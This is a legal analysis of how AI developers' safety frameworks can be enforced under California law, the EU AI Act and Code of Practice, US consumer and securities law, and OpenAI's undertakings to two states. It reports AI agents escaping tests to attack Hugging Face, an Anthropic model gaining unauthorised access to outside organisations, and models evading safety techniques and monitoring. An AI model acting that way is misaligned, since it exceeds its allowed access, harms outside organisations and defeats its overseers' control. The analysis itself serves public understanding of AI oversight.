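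OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. His claim has some support, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of the Hugging Face incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But if the problem was well known before July, the state can more easily show that the intrusion was foreseeable. The state could also cite the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, where OpenAI had acknowledged five months earlier that its monitoring of internal use could not prevent harm.

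The dispute over the investigation shows how hard it can be for a government to learn what happened inside an AI developer. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of repeatedly obstructing its inquiries. OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons to withhold some material, such as security or legal privilege. A lawsuit gives the state another way to get the information, because a judge can rule on a company's objections and order it to produce documents.

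### How the Unfair Competition Law works

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The state needs to prove only one of the three. Each part of the law could apply in a different way to the developer that promises two weeks of outside testing and stops after six days:

- **Unlawful:** The state can use a violation of another law as the basis for its claim. If the two-week test was in the developer's SB 53 framework, stopping early violated SB 53 and could also be an unlawful business practice.
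- **Fraudulent:** If the developer told customers that the test had lasted two weeks, the state could argue that the statement was likely to deceive them. It would not have to show that the developer intended to deceive anyone.
- **Unfair:** A practice can be unfair even if no other law forbids it. The state might argue that releasing a dangerous model after so little testing created risks for the public that outweighed any benefit.

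The fraud claim depends heavily on how definite OpenAI's statements were. A promise of constant monitoring is easy to compare with what happened, but OpenAI often used more cautious language in its framework. For instance, it described its detailed examples of safeguards as illustrations and warned readers not to treat them as a definitive checklist. OpenAI could argue that nobody should have understood such examples as promises.

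In the announcement quoted in *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026), Bonta said that OpenAI both "knowingly tested a dangerous product" without proper oversight and misled the public about it.

### How public nuisance works

A public nuisance is something that interferes with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. Traditional examples include a polluted river and a blocked road. A public authority can ask a court to order whoever is responsible to remove the problem, a remedy called abatement.

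California argues that OpenAI's way of developing models is a nuisance because it endangers critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's "unsafe experiments".

This is an unusual use of the law because the Hugging Face intrusion ended after a few days, whereas a harm such as river pollution continues until someone cleans it up. The state argues that the danger continues and cites the dozens of other incidents as evidence. OpenAI has said that it is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. It could argue that these changes have already dealt with the danger, or at least that a court does not need to design its own.

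A nuisance claim does not require a breach of the developer's safety framework, because a developer could follow its framework and still create a nuisance if its tests put the public at risk. If a developer skips a required test on a model that turns out to be harmless, it has breached its framework, but the state would struggle to show a public nuisance.

### Why the state did not lead with SB 53

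The first page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's provision on public nuisance, but not SB 53's penalty section. The news reports by Boone, Johnson, Lecher and Xinhua do not mention an SB 53 claim. The complaint may still allege an SB 53 violation, because the state can use one to show an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law without seeking SB 53's own penalties.

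One explanation is that SB 53 may not cover the incident. The Next Web, citing Politico, reported in August that the intrusion fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, which OpenAI was then asking California to extend.

That explanation is incomplete because an incident can fall outside SB 53's reporting rules while the conduct that led to it breaches the developer's published framework, which the law separately requires the developer to follow. The state might have a case under SB 53 if it could show that OpenAI's framework required particular controls on its July tests and that OpenAI left them out. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows how difficult it can be to establish what the framework requires.

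The general laws let the state avoid much of this argument. It can use anything OpenAI told the public, including blog posts, to prove deception, and it can focus on the danger to prove a nuisance. Bonta does not explain his choice in the statements these reports quote, so his reasons can only be inferred. The available remedies suggest another reason.

### What a court could order

California is asking the court for civil penalties, the return of any money OpenAI improperly obtained, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and remove the danger.

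The civil penalties are small for each violation. According to Xinhua, the state is seeking $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each defendant. A court would have to find 400 violations by one defendant to match a single maximum penalty under SB 53:

$2,500 × 400 = $1,000,000

If both defendants were liable for the same violations, 200 would be enough. The total could still be large, depending on how the court counts violations. The court might count each loss of control or each agent that took part in the attack. In cases about misleading statements, California courts have sometimes counted each person who received the statement. The last row below uses an invented figure of 100,000 customers to show how much difference that could make.

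| Method of counting | Violations | Maximum for one defendant | Maximum for both defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for the whole episode | 1 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| One for each loss of control | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| One for each agent in the attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| One for each customer misled | 100,000 | $250 million | $500 million |

A court can impose much less than the maximum, and the state would have to prove that the statements were misleading before it could count each recipient toward the penalty. Still, if OpenAI misled many customers, the total penalty could be far larger under the Unfair Competition Law than under SB 53. SB 53's penalty would be much larger for a single skipped test that the company never mentioned to anyone.

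The state may find it hard to calculate the profits it is claiming, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models that OpenAI was testing, not selling. The state would need to connect the alleged violations to money the company earned elsewhere, perhaps by showing that customers paid for its products because they believed its safety assurances.

A court order to change how OpenAI works could have more effect than the fines. SB 53's penalty section does not provide for such an order, but in this case the state could ask the court to require secure test environments, constant supervision of agents, or outside inspections. The two sides could also agree to such terms in a settlement.

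A court order would also be harder to escape than a safety framework. OpenAI can change its framework by publishing a new version, and it can decide for itself what an ambiguous sentence was supposed to mean. It would have to persuade a judge to change a court order, and it could face further penalties for disobeying one.

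## What can the European Union do when a developer breaks its framework?

Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover and have the model taken off the EU market. Breaking a safety framework does not by itself break the Act, even if the developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice, but it may be good evidence that the developer neglected one of its legal duties.

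### Duties in the Act and commitments in the Code

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. If a developer skipped a pathogen test on a model just below California's threshold, the European rules could still apply.

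Under the duties reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a provider must evaluate its model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to meet them for models that were already on the market.

Safety frameworks come from the Code of Practice, which companies can choose whether to sign. Article 55 does not mention them. The Code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers with systemic-risk models, according to the European Commission. The chapter contains ten commitments, the first of which is to write a framework, follow it and keep it up to date (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025).

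### What signatories promise to do about a breach

A signatory's framework must describe how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk, including its definitions of risk tiers, the safeguards each tier requires, and when the company will run extra tests during development. The chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A pathogen test is therefore central to what the chapter covers, but the company chooses many of the details, such as whether outside testers get two weeks or three days.

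The signatory must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it. Updates have the same deadline and must include a changelog with reasons. The AI Office should normally also have a report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards by the time the model goes on the market. It could compare the two documents and notice that a promised test was missing, which the public often can't do.

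The framework assessment is the commitment most relevant to a breach. Signatories must carry one out at least every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think their adherence has been materially undermined. They must list any instances of non-adherence since the last assessment, with the reasons, and identify what they need to do to comply in future. If they see a risk of further lapses, they must write a remediation plan. OpenAI's promise of a remediation plan closely follows this part of the Code.

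A signatory that stopped its two-week outside test after six days would have to record the lapse in its next assessment and explain it. It would not have to discipline anyone or delay a release, and the chapter sets no separate deadline for reporting an ordinary lapse to the AI Office. The AI Office would probably find out from the model report, from a later update or by asking.

Signatories must also make particular people responsible for systemic risk. The chapter separates those who oversee risk management, those who own the risk, those who support and monitor the work, and those who check it independently. This should make it harder for a manager who cut a test short to be the only judge of whether that was acceptable. Signatories must give these people enough staff, money and information to do the job.

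The rules on serious incidents are stricter about time. After learning that a model was involved in an incident, the signatory must send an initial report within:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

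A shortened test that harmed nobody would not trigger any of these deadlines. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face looks much more like a serious cybersecurity breach.

The chapter is weaker on retaliation against staff who take information about systemic risks to the authorities. It treats not retaliating as one sign of a healthy risk culture, alongside others such as telling staff about the whistleblower policy every year. An employee would do better to rely on the EU Whistleblower Directive where it applies.

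### Is departing from the Code an infringement?

Departing from the Code is not in itself an infringement of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four grounds for fining a provider: infringing the relevant provisions of the Act, mishandling a request for information, refusing a measure the Commission has requested, and refusing access to a model. Breaking a code of practice or a company's own framework is not among them.

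A provider that departs from the Code loses a convenient way to show that it complies with the Act. Under *Article 55*, a provider that does not adhere to an approved code or follow a European standard "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". The developer with the six-day test could try to show that the testers had found everything they were likely to find, or that its own staff had done equivalent work. If the Commission accepted either argument, the developer would have broken its framework and departed from the Code without infringing the Act.

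The Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a provider could also follow a weak framework exactly and still fail to reduce a serious risk.

The Code and the law may differ less in practice than on paper. The Act requires evaluation that reflects the state of the art but gives little detail, so the Commission needs something to compare a company's conduct with. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's safety chapter as "a minimum standard of practice" that may shape expectations worldwide. A developer that promised two weeks because it thought that much time was necessary would also struggle to justify taking only six days.

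The Code can also affect the size of a fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider commitments made under a code, but it doesn't specify whether they raise or lower the amount. A company that kept most of its commitments could reasonably ask for leniency. The Commission might see a company that signed the Code and then ignored its commitments as more blameworthy than one that never signed, but it has not yet decided a case.

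### From a six-day test to a fine

Only the Commission can enforce the rules for model providers, and it must entrust the work to the AI Office, according to Springlex's copy of the law, *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*. A national regulator that discovered the shortened test could not fine the developer under these rules.

A case would probably go through these steps:

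1. **Discovery.** The AI Office reads about the test in the company's documents or receives a tip. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, describes three channels that opened in August 2026: a complaint tool for the public, another for businesses that build on a provider's model, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers.
2. **Request for information.** The Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires, or anything else it needs to assess compliance, according to Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*. It could ask for the testing logs and the messages in which managers decided to stop.
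3. **Evaluation.** If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts.
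4. **Finding.** The Commission has to show that the developer infringed the Act, and that it did so intentionally or negligently. The broken promise is useful evidence on both points. A manager who knew about the two-week commitment and stopped the test anyway can hardly call it an accident.
5. **Decision.** The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine. The developer can then go to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

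The fourth step is the hardest. California's Attorney General only has to show that a large developer failed to follow its published framework, while the Commission has to show that the failure also broke a duty in the Act.

The Commission would have a much simpler case if the developer answered a formal request for information dishonestly. If the developer said the test had lasted two weeks when it had lasted six days, the Commission could fine it for supplying incorrect information, whether or not six days were enough. The maximum fine is the same for an incomplete or misleading answer.

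### Ordering changes and removing a model

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may also request that a provider reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that refuses.

One part of Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU. It doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. To demand a better safeguard, the Commission would first have to evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Commission might therefore be able to fine a developer for the shortened test but not to order it to run the missing eight days, unless the model itself looked dangerous.

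The separate power to restrict or recall a model has no such condition, but its use must be "necessary and appropriate". Recalling a harmless model because its developer shortened a test would probably fail that standard. If a dangerous model is missing safeguards, losing access to the EU market could cost its developer far more than the fine.

The Commission can also settle. During talks with the AI Office, a provider can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. For example, a company could offer to let outsiders test every new model for two weeks. Once that promise was binding, the company could no longer drop it by publishing a new version of its framework. The penalty for breaking such a commitment is less clear, because Article 101 does not mention these breaches separately. The Commission would presumably treat one like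 a refusal to take a requested measure.

### How large the fine could be

The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the calculation is:

€10 billion × 0.03 = €300 million

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed amount applies and is a larger share of the company's turnover.

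| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million | 3% |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion | 3% |

A fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about eleven days of turnover. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53 equals less than an hour of revenue. The larger fine weakens the incentive to release early. If a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion skipped a two-week test, its turnover during those two weeks would have to rise by 78% for the gain to exceed the maximum EU fine, compared with 0.3% under SB 53.

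However, the Commission would be unlikely to impose the maximum fine for one shortened test. It must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be proportionate. A developer that repeatedly released dangerous models without testing them would be much more likely to receive the maximum.

### Signatories and companies that refused

The Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had refused to sign in July, when its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

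| | Signed the whole Code | Signed only the safety chapter | Refused to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position taken in summer 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | xAI | Meta |
| Article 55 duties for a systemic-risk model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Way of showing compliance with those duties | The Code | The Code | Other adequate means |
| Way of showing compliance on transparency and copyright | The Code | Other adequate means | Other adequate means |
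| Promise to assess its own adherence to a framework | Yes | Yes | None under the Code |
| Maximum fine | 3% or €15 million | 3% or €15 million | 3% or €15 million |

If xAI breaches its safety framework, it is in the same position as OpenAI or Anthropic, because it signed the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It did not sign the chapters on transparency and copyright, which affects how it proves that it documents its models and respects copyright.

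Meta refused to sign the Code, but the law still applies to it. If Meta broke its own framework, it would not be breaching the Code, and it has not promised to give the AI Office an assessment of the lapse. But it has to persuade the Commission that it meets its Article 55 duties in some other way. If it cited its framework as evidence, a breach would weaken that evidence. The Commission also warned in its July 2025 guidelines that providers outside the Code could expect more requests for information.

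### What the AI Office has done so far

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For the year before that, providers had to follow the rules, but the Commission could not fine them.

A late change to the Act did not move that date. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments enacted as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and banned systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It did not change the fines or the powers to request measures from model providers. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that it also gave the AI Office new enforcement powers, mainly over AI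 systems that companies build on their own models.

The powers took effect less than two weeks after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the intrusion from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to be more active.

On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 providers received them, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), and some of the questions concerned copyright rather than safety. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, had found the AI Office very cooperative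 until then and took the requests as a sign that it now expected companies to be ready.

The Commission's tone hardened in September, when its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

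By October, the AI Office was concentrating on OpenAI and Anthropic. During testing, an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing Euronews, that the documents the two companies had volunteered did not satisfy the AI Office, which followed up with formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office's requests to providers dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. A safety framework should cover all these subjects, so the AI Office may learn from the replies whether the companies' practices match their promises.

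In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By then, the Commission had not announced any fine, compulsory measure or recall against a model provider.

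Critics want the Commission to move faster. In a November open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, signatories including the AI researcher Stuart Russell called for the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including how much computing power a company used or what its tests found.

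### Does the Act cover models that escape during testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Act doesn't cover their incidents, whether or not they breached their frameworks, because the incidents happened during tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for those purposes. Constantin reports that lawyers doubt the Act covers the incidents.

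The Commission can reasonably reply that the Act covers some risks that arise before release. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and this would mean little if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act also covers models that a company uses internally in processes essential to a product or service it provides to others.

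The answer may depend on which models were involved. The exemption more clearly covers an experimental model that never reached the EU market than a new version of a model already on sale. According to Cornelißen, the Commission would not comment in September on which versions were available in the EU.

The exemption would help the developer with the six-day test less. Stopping the test might be exempt while the model was still in the laboratory, but once the company sold the model in the EU, it would be a provider and would have to show that it had evaluated the model properly.

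OpenAI could also object that the Hugging Face intrusion happened in July, when the safety duties applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. A court might be reluctant to allow a fine for conduct that ended before that power began on 2 August. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found a failure that continued after that date, such as a faulty risk assessment that the company had not corrected.

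## Can consumer, securities or contract law enforce a framework?

Consumer and securities law can penalize a developer that makes false statements about its safety framework. They are much weaker against a developer that breaks a promise and says nothing about it. Contract law helps only people who have an agreement with the developer.

Consumer, securities and contract law matter because SB 53 and the EU Code don't cover every promise a developer makes. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, found that the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53 and the Code, leaves out several commitments in the company's Preparedness Framework. One is to stop developing a model further once it reaches the Critical level. Another is to have outsiders test models and safeguards. In the newer framework, OpenAI says only that it "may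 solicit and obtain input". If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, California might have to rely on a more general law.

The table applies each general route to the developer that promised two weeks of outside testing and stopped after six days.

| Route | Who can sue | What they could win | Is the shortened test enough by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal consumer law | Federal Trade Commission | An order with years of monitoring, then large fines if the developer breaks the order | Probably not, unless the developer misled consumers about it |
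| Securities law | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | Compensation for investors' losses; fines | No, someone must have misled investors |
| OpenAI's 2025 undertakings to California | The Attorney General | Probably a court order to keep them | No |
| Contract with a customer | The customer | Compensation or a way out of the contract | Only if the contract includes the framework |
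| Private suit under the Unfair Competition Law | Anyone who lost money or property because of the practice | A court order and refunds | Only if it cost the person suing something |

### Broken promises to consumers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC enforces it, and consumers cannot sue under it. Under a 1983 FTC policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

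The closest precedents for enforcing a safety framework are cases about privacy policies. No general federal law requires a company to have a privacy policy, but the FTC has used section 5 for more than twenty years against companies that published one and didn't follow it. Snapchat, for example, told users that their messages disappeared for good, although recipients had several easy ways to save them. In 2014 it settled with the FTC, accepting twenty years of outside privacy monitoring but paying no fine.

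Facebook shows what can happen after the FTC accuses a company of deception. In 2011 the agency said Facebook had told users they could keep information private and then let others see it. Facebook accepted an order not to mislead users about privacy again. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle FTC charges that it had broken that order. The penalty was about 9% of its revenue for the previous year, three times the highest share of revenue the EU could fine a model provider under the AI Act.

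The analogy with a safety framework holds in important respects, because a framework is also a public document that a company writes for itself, and the FTC could compare it with what the company did. If the developer announced that outside testers had spent two weeks on its filters when they had not, the claim would be specific and false. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material.

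The analogy with privacy policies is weaker for promises that mainly protect non-customers. A privacy policy tells customers what will happen to their own data, so they have an obvious reason to care, whereas a pathogen test mainly protects strangers, most of whom will never use the model. The developer could try to rebut the presumption that the promise mattered to customers by showing that hardly any subscribers had heard of the test or chosen the product because of it. That argument would be less convincing if the developer sold to hospitals or banks and used the framework in its sales material.

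A change to a safety framework would also be harder for users to challenge as unfair than a change to a privacy policy. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which sold reading programmes, for loosening its privacy policy and applying the new version to data it had already collected. Gateway's customers had handed over that data under the old terms, whereas users of an AI model don't usually give the developer anything in return for a particular safety test.

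The FTC could also call a practice unfair without identifying any false statement. It would have to show that the practice caused or was likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits did not outweigh the injury. Releasing a dangerous model without the promised filters might qualify, but shortening a test on a harmless model would not, because it would be unlikely to injure consumers.

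The main limit on a first case is the money the FTC can obtain. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended its quickest way to recover consumers' money. A company that breaks an existing order can owe more than $50,000 for each violation. For a developer with no order against it, a first settlement would cost little, but it might turn a voluntary promise into one that the FTC could enforce for two decades.

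Every state has its own consumer protection law, and some states are already using theirs or similar powers against AI developers. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026). In September, Florida asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the judge had not ruled by mid-November. Eight more states sued in October. These cases mostly concern what ChatGPT told its users, including teenagers, rather than whether OpenAI followed its framework, but they show that a state may ask for much more than a fine.

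### When a broken promise misleads investors

Investors have a stronger financial reason to sue than most consumers do. The main US law against securities fraud, section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, covers shares in private companies as well as listed ones. An investor must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something material. The investor must also have relied on the statement when buying or selling, and lost money because of it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can bring a case without proving reliance or loss.

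Courts have been reluctant to treat a company's code of conduct as such a statement. The leading case is *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard*. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after the company found that he had broken its ethics code by concealing a relationship with a contractor and filing inaccurate expense reports. The share price fell, and a pension fund argued that the company had misled investors by promoting its high ethical standards while Hurd was ignoring them.

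A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017. It called such a code "inherently aspirational" because the code describes how people should behave without implying that everyone always does. The court also noted that the SEC's rules call for companies to publish their codes. If publishing one amounted to a promise of perfect compliance, almost any misconduct by an executive could become securities fraud.

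*Singh v. Cigna* applied similar reasoning to statements about legal compliance. In 2016, US regulators temporarily barred the health insurer Cigna from enrolling new Medicare patients in some plans because of serious compliance failures. Investors pointed to its code of ethics, which stressed the importance of obeying the law, and to its statement that it had policies and procedures for doing so. In 2019, another appeals court called the code "a textbook example of puffery" and found the statements too general for a reasonable investor to rely on.

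A safety framework resembles these codes when it says that a company takes catastrophic risk seriously or strives to lead on safety, but it differs when it makes precise commitments. Hewlett-Packard's code set out ideals for thousands of employees, whereas a promise of two weeks of outside testing concerns one procedure that the company controls. Securities rules call for companies to disclose an ethics code, but California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks as well as publish them, so an investor could argue that a framework describes what the company is legally bound to do.

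The developer's choice of words still matters a great deal. An investor would find it very hard to claim that a missed goal in Anthropic's safety roadmap was a lie, because the company does not present its goals there as firm commitments. The table uses invented statements to show how a court might treat different wording.

| Invented statement | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do." | Too vague to be false |
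| "Our policy is to give outside testers two weeks." | Accurate as a description of the policy, but possibly misleading if managers routinely ignore it |
| "We will give outside testers two weeks with our next model." | A promise about the future; misleading if the company already planned to break it |
| "Outside testers spent two weeks on this model." | A factual claim, so actionable if false and material |

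Investors in other industries have obtained large settlements over safety claims they said were misleading. After an explosion killed 29 miners at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in 2010, investors accused the company of publishing a false injury rate and exaggerating its commitment to safety. A federal judge let the case go ahead in 2012, and it later settled for $265 million.

That case also points to a weakness in using securities law to enforce a framework. Massey's investors lost money because the explosion destroyed confidence in the company. If the six-day test came to light and the model was harmless, the developer's share price might barely move, and investors would have no loss to recover. The law compensates people who paid too much for shares, so the size of a claim depends on the market's reaction, not on how much the breach endangered the public.

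### Anthropic's registration statement

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a registration statement. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue over a material falsehood or omission in the statement without proving that the company intended to mislead them. They normally don't have to show that they read it either. Congress also excluded initial public offerings from the protection it gives listed companies for predictions and plans.

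Suppose an investor bought 100 shares for $50 each in the offering, and they were worth $40 when the investor sued. The claim would be:

100 × ($50 − $40) = $1,000

The company could reduce this by proving that something else caused part of the fall. Across a large offering, though, the total could reach billions of dollars, far more than SB 53's penalties.

Anthropic filed for its offering on 26 October 2026. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it links its unusual governance to its commitment to AI safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This wording commits the directors to weighing safety but not to a particular test or threshold, and investors would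 struggle to prove it false by pointing to one breach.

The risk section is more specific and takes up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic warns that its models write much of its code and do a growing part of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or operate outside the company's controls. It also says that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". A developer that can't measure a model's behaviour reliably may be unable to tell whether it has met the safety standard in its own framework.

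Readers disagreed about how frank the filing was. Nolan called the risk disclosures perhaps the wildest from any company going public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic had understated both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also took the filing to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. If that is right, an investor could hardly complain later that Anthropic had failed to slow down alone. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic added text on AI safety when it amended the filing.

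Warnings like these protect a company, because investors can't easily claim to be surprised by a risk they read about. But a warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook told investors in 2017 that misuse of its users' data could harm its business, when it already knew that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had misused some. In 2023, a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue over that warning. A developer would take a similar risk if it warned that it "may not always" follow its safety framework while its executives knew of a serious recent breach.

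Anthropic's new shareholders will have little power to respond to a breach by voting. Its founders will hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust will generally elect a majority of the directors. Delaware law does let large shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue if the directors fail to balance its interests. In a listed company, they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $20 million worth, whichever is less. A pattern of ignored safety commitments would be good evidence in such a case, but the law protects directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, even if it turned out badly.

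### OpenAI's undertakings to two states

In October 2025, OpenAI made safety promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware because it needed them not to oppose its restructuring. These promises are much harder to change than a framework.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), directors of OpenAI's new for-profit company may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee gets an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety, backed by a contract between the two organisations. OpenAI must tell the Attorney General before it makes any material change to the committee's authority, which includes the power to stop a release. Senior staff must be available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter.

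Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the memorandum without the Attorney General's written consent.

Delaware obtained similar commitments in a separate statement. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), starting a year after the restructuring, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the head of the safety committee, must not sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI also wrote the rule about considering only the mission into the company's certificate of incorporation, as the attorneys general required.

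However, the memorandum doesn't mention the Preparedness Framework, and it refers to "applicable risk thresholds" only to make clear that they don't limit the committee. OpenAI could therefore break its framework without breaking its agreement with California. For example, OpenAI wrote in the framework that it would update the document before any model reached a Critical level, but the memorandum doesn't require that update. When Not For Private Gain published its review in September 2026, OpenAI had declared that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and had announced that it would update the framework, but had not yet done so.

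A breach of the framework could still be evidence that OpenAI had broken the agreement. If directors approved a six-day test because a longer one would cost too much revenue, they would have considered something the agreement requires them to ignore. California would need minutes or messages to prove that they did. If a manager cut the test short without telling the board, a rule about how directors decide would be of little use.

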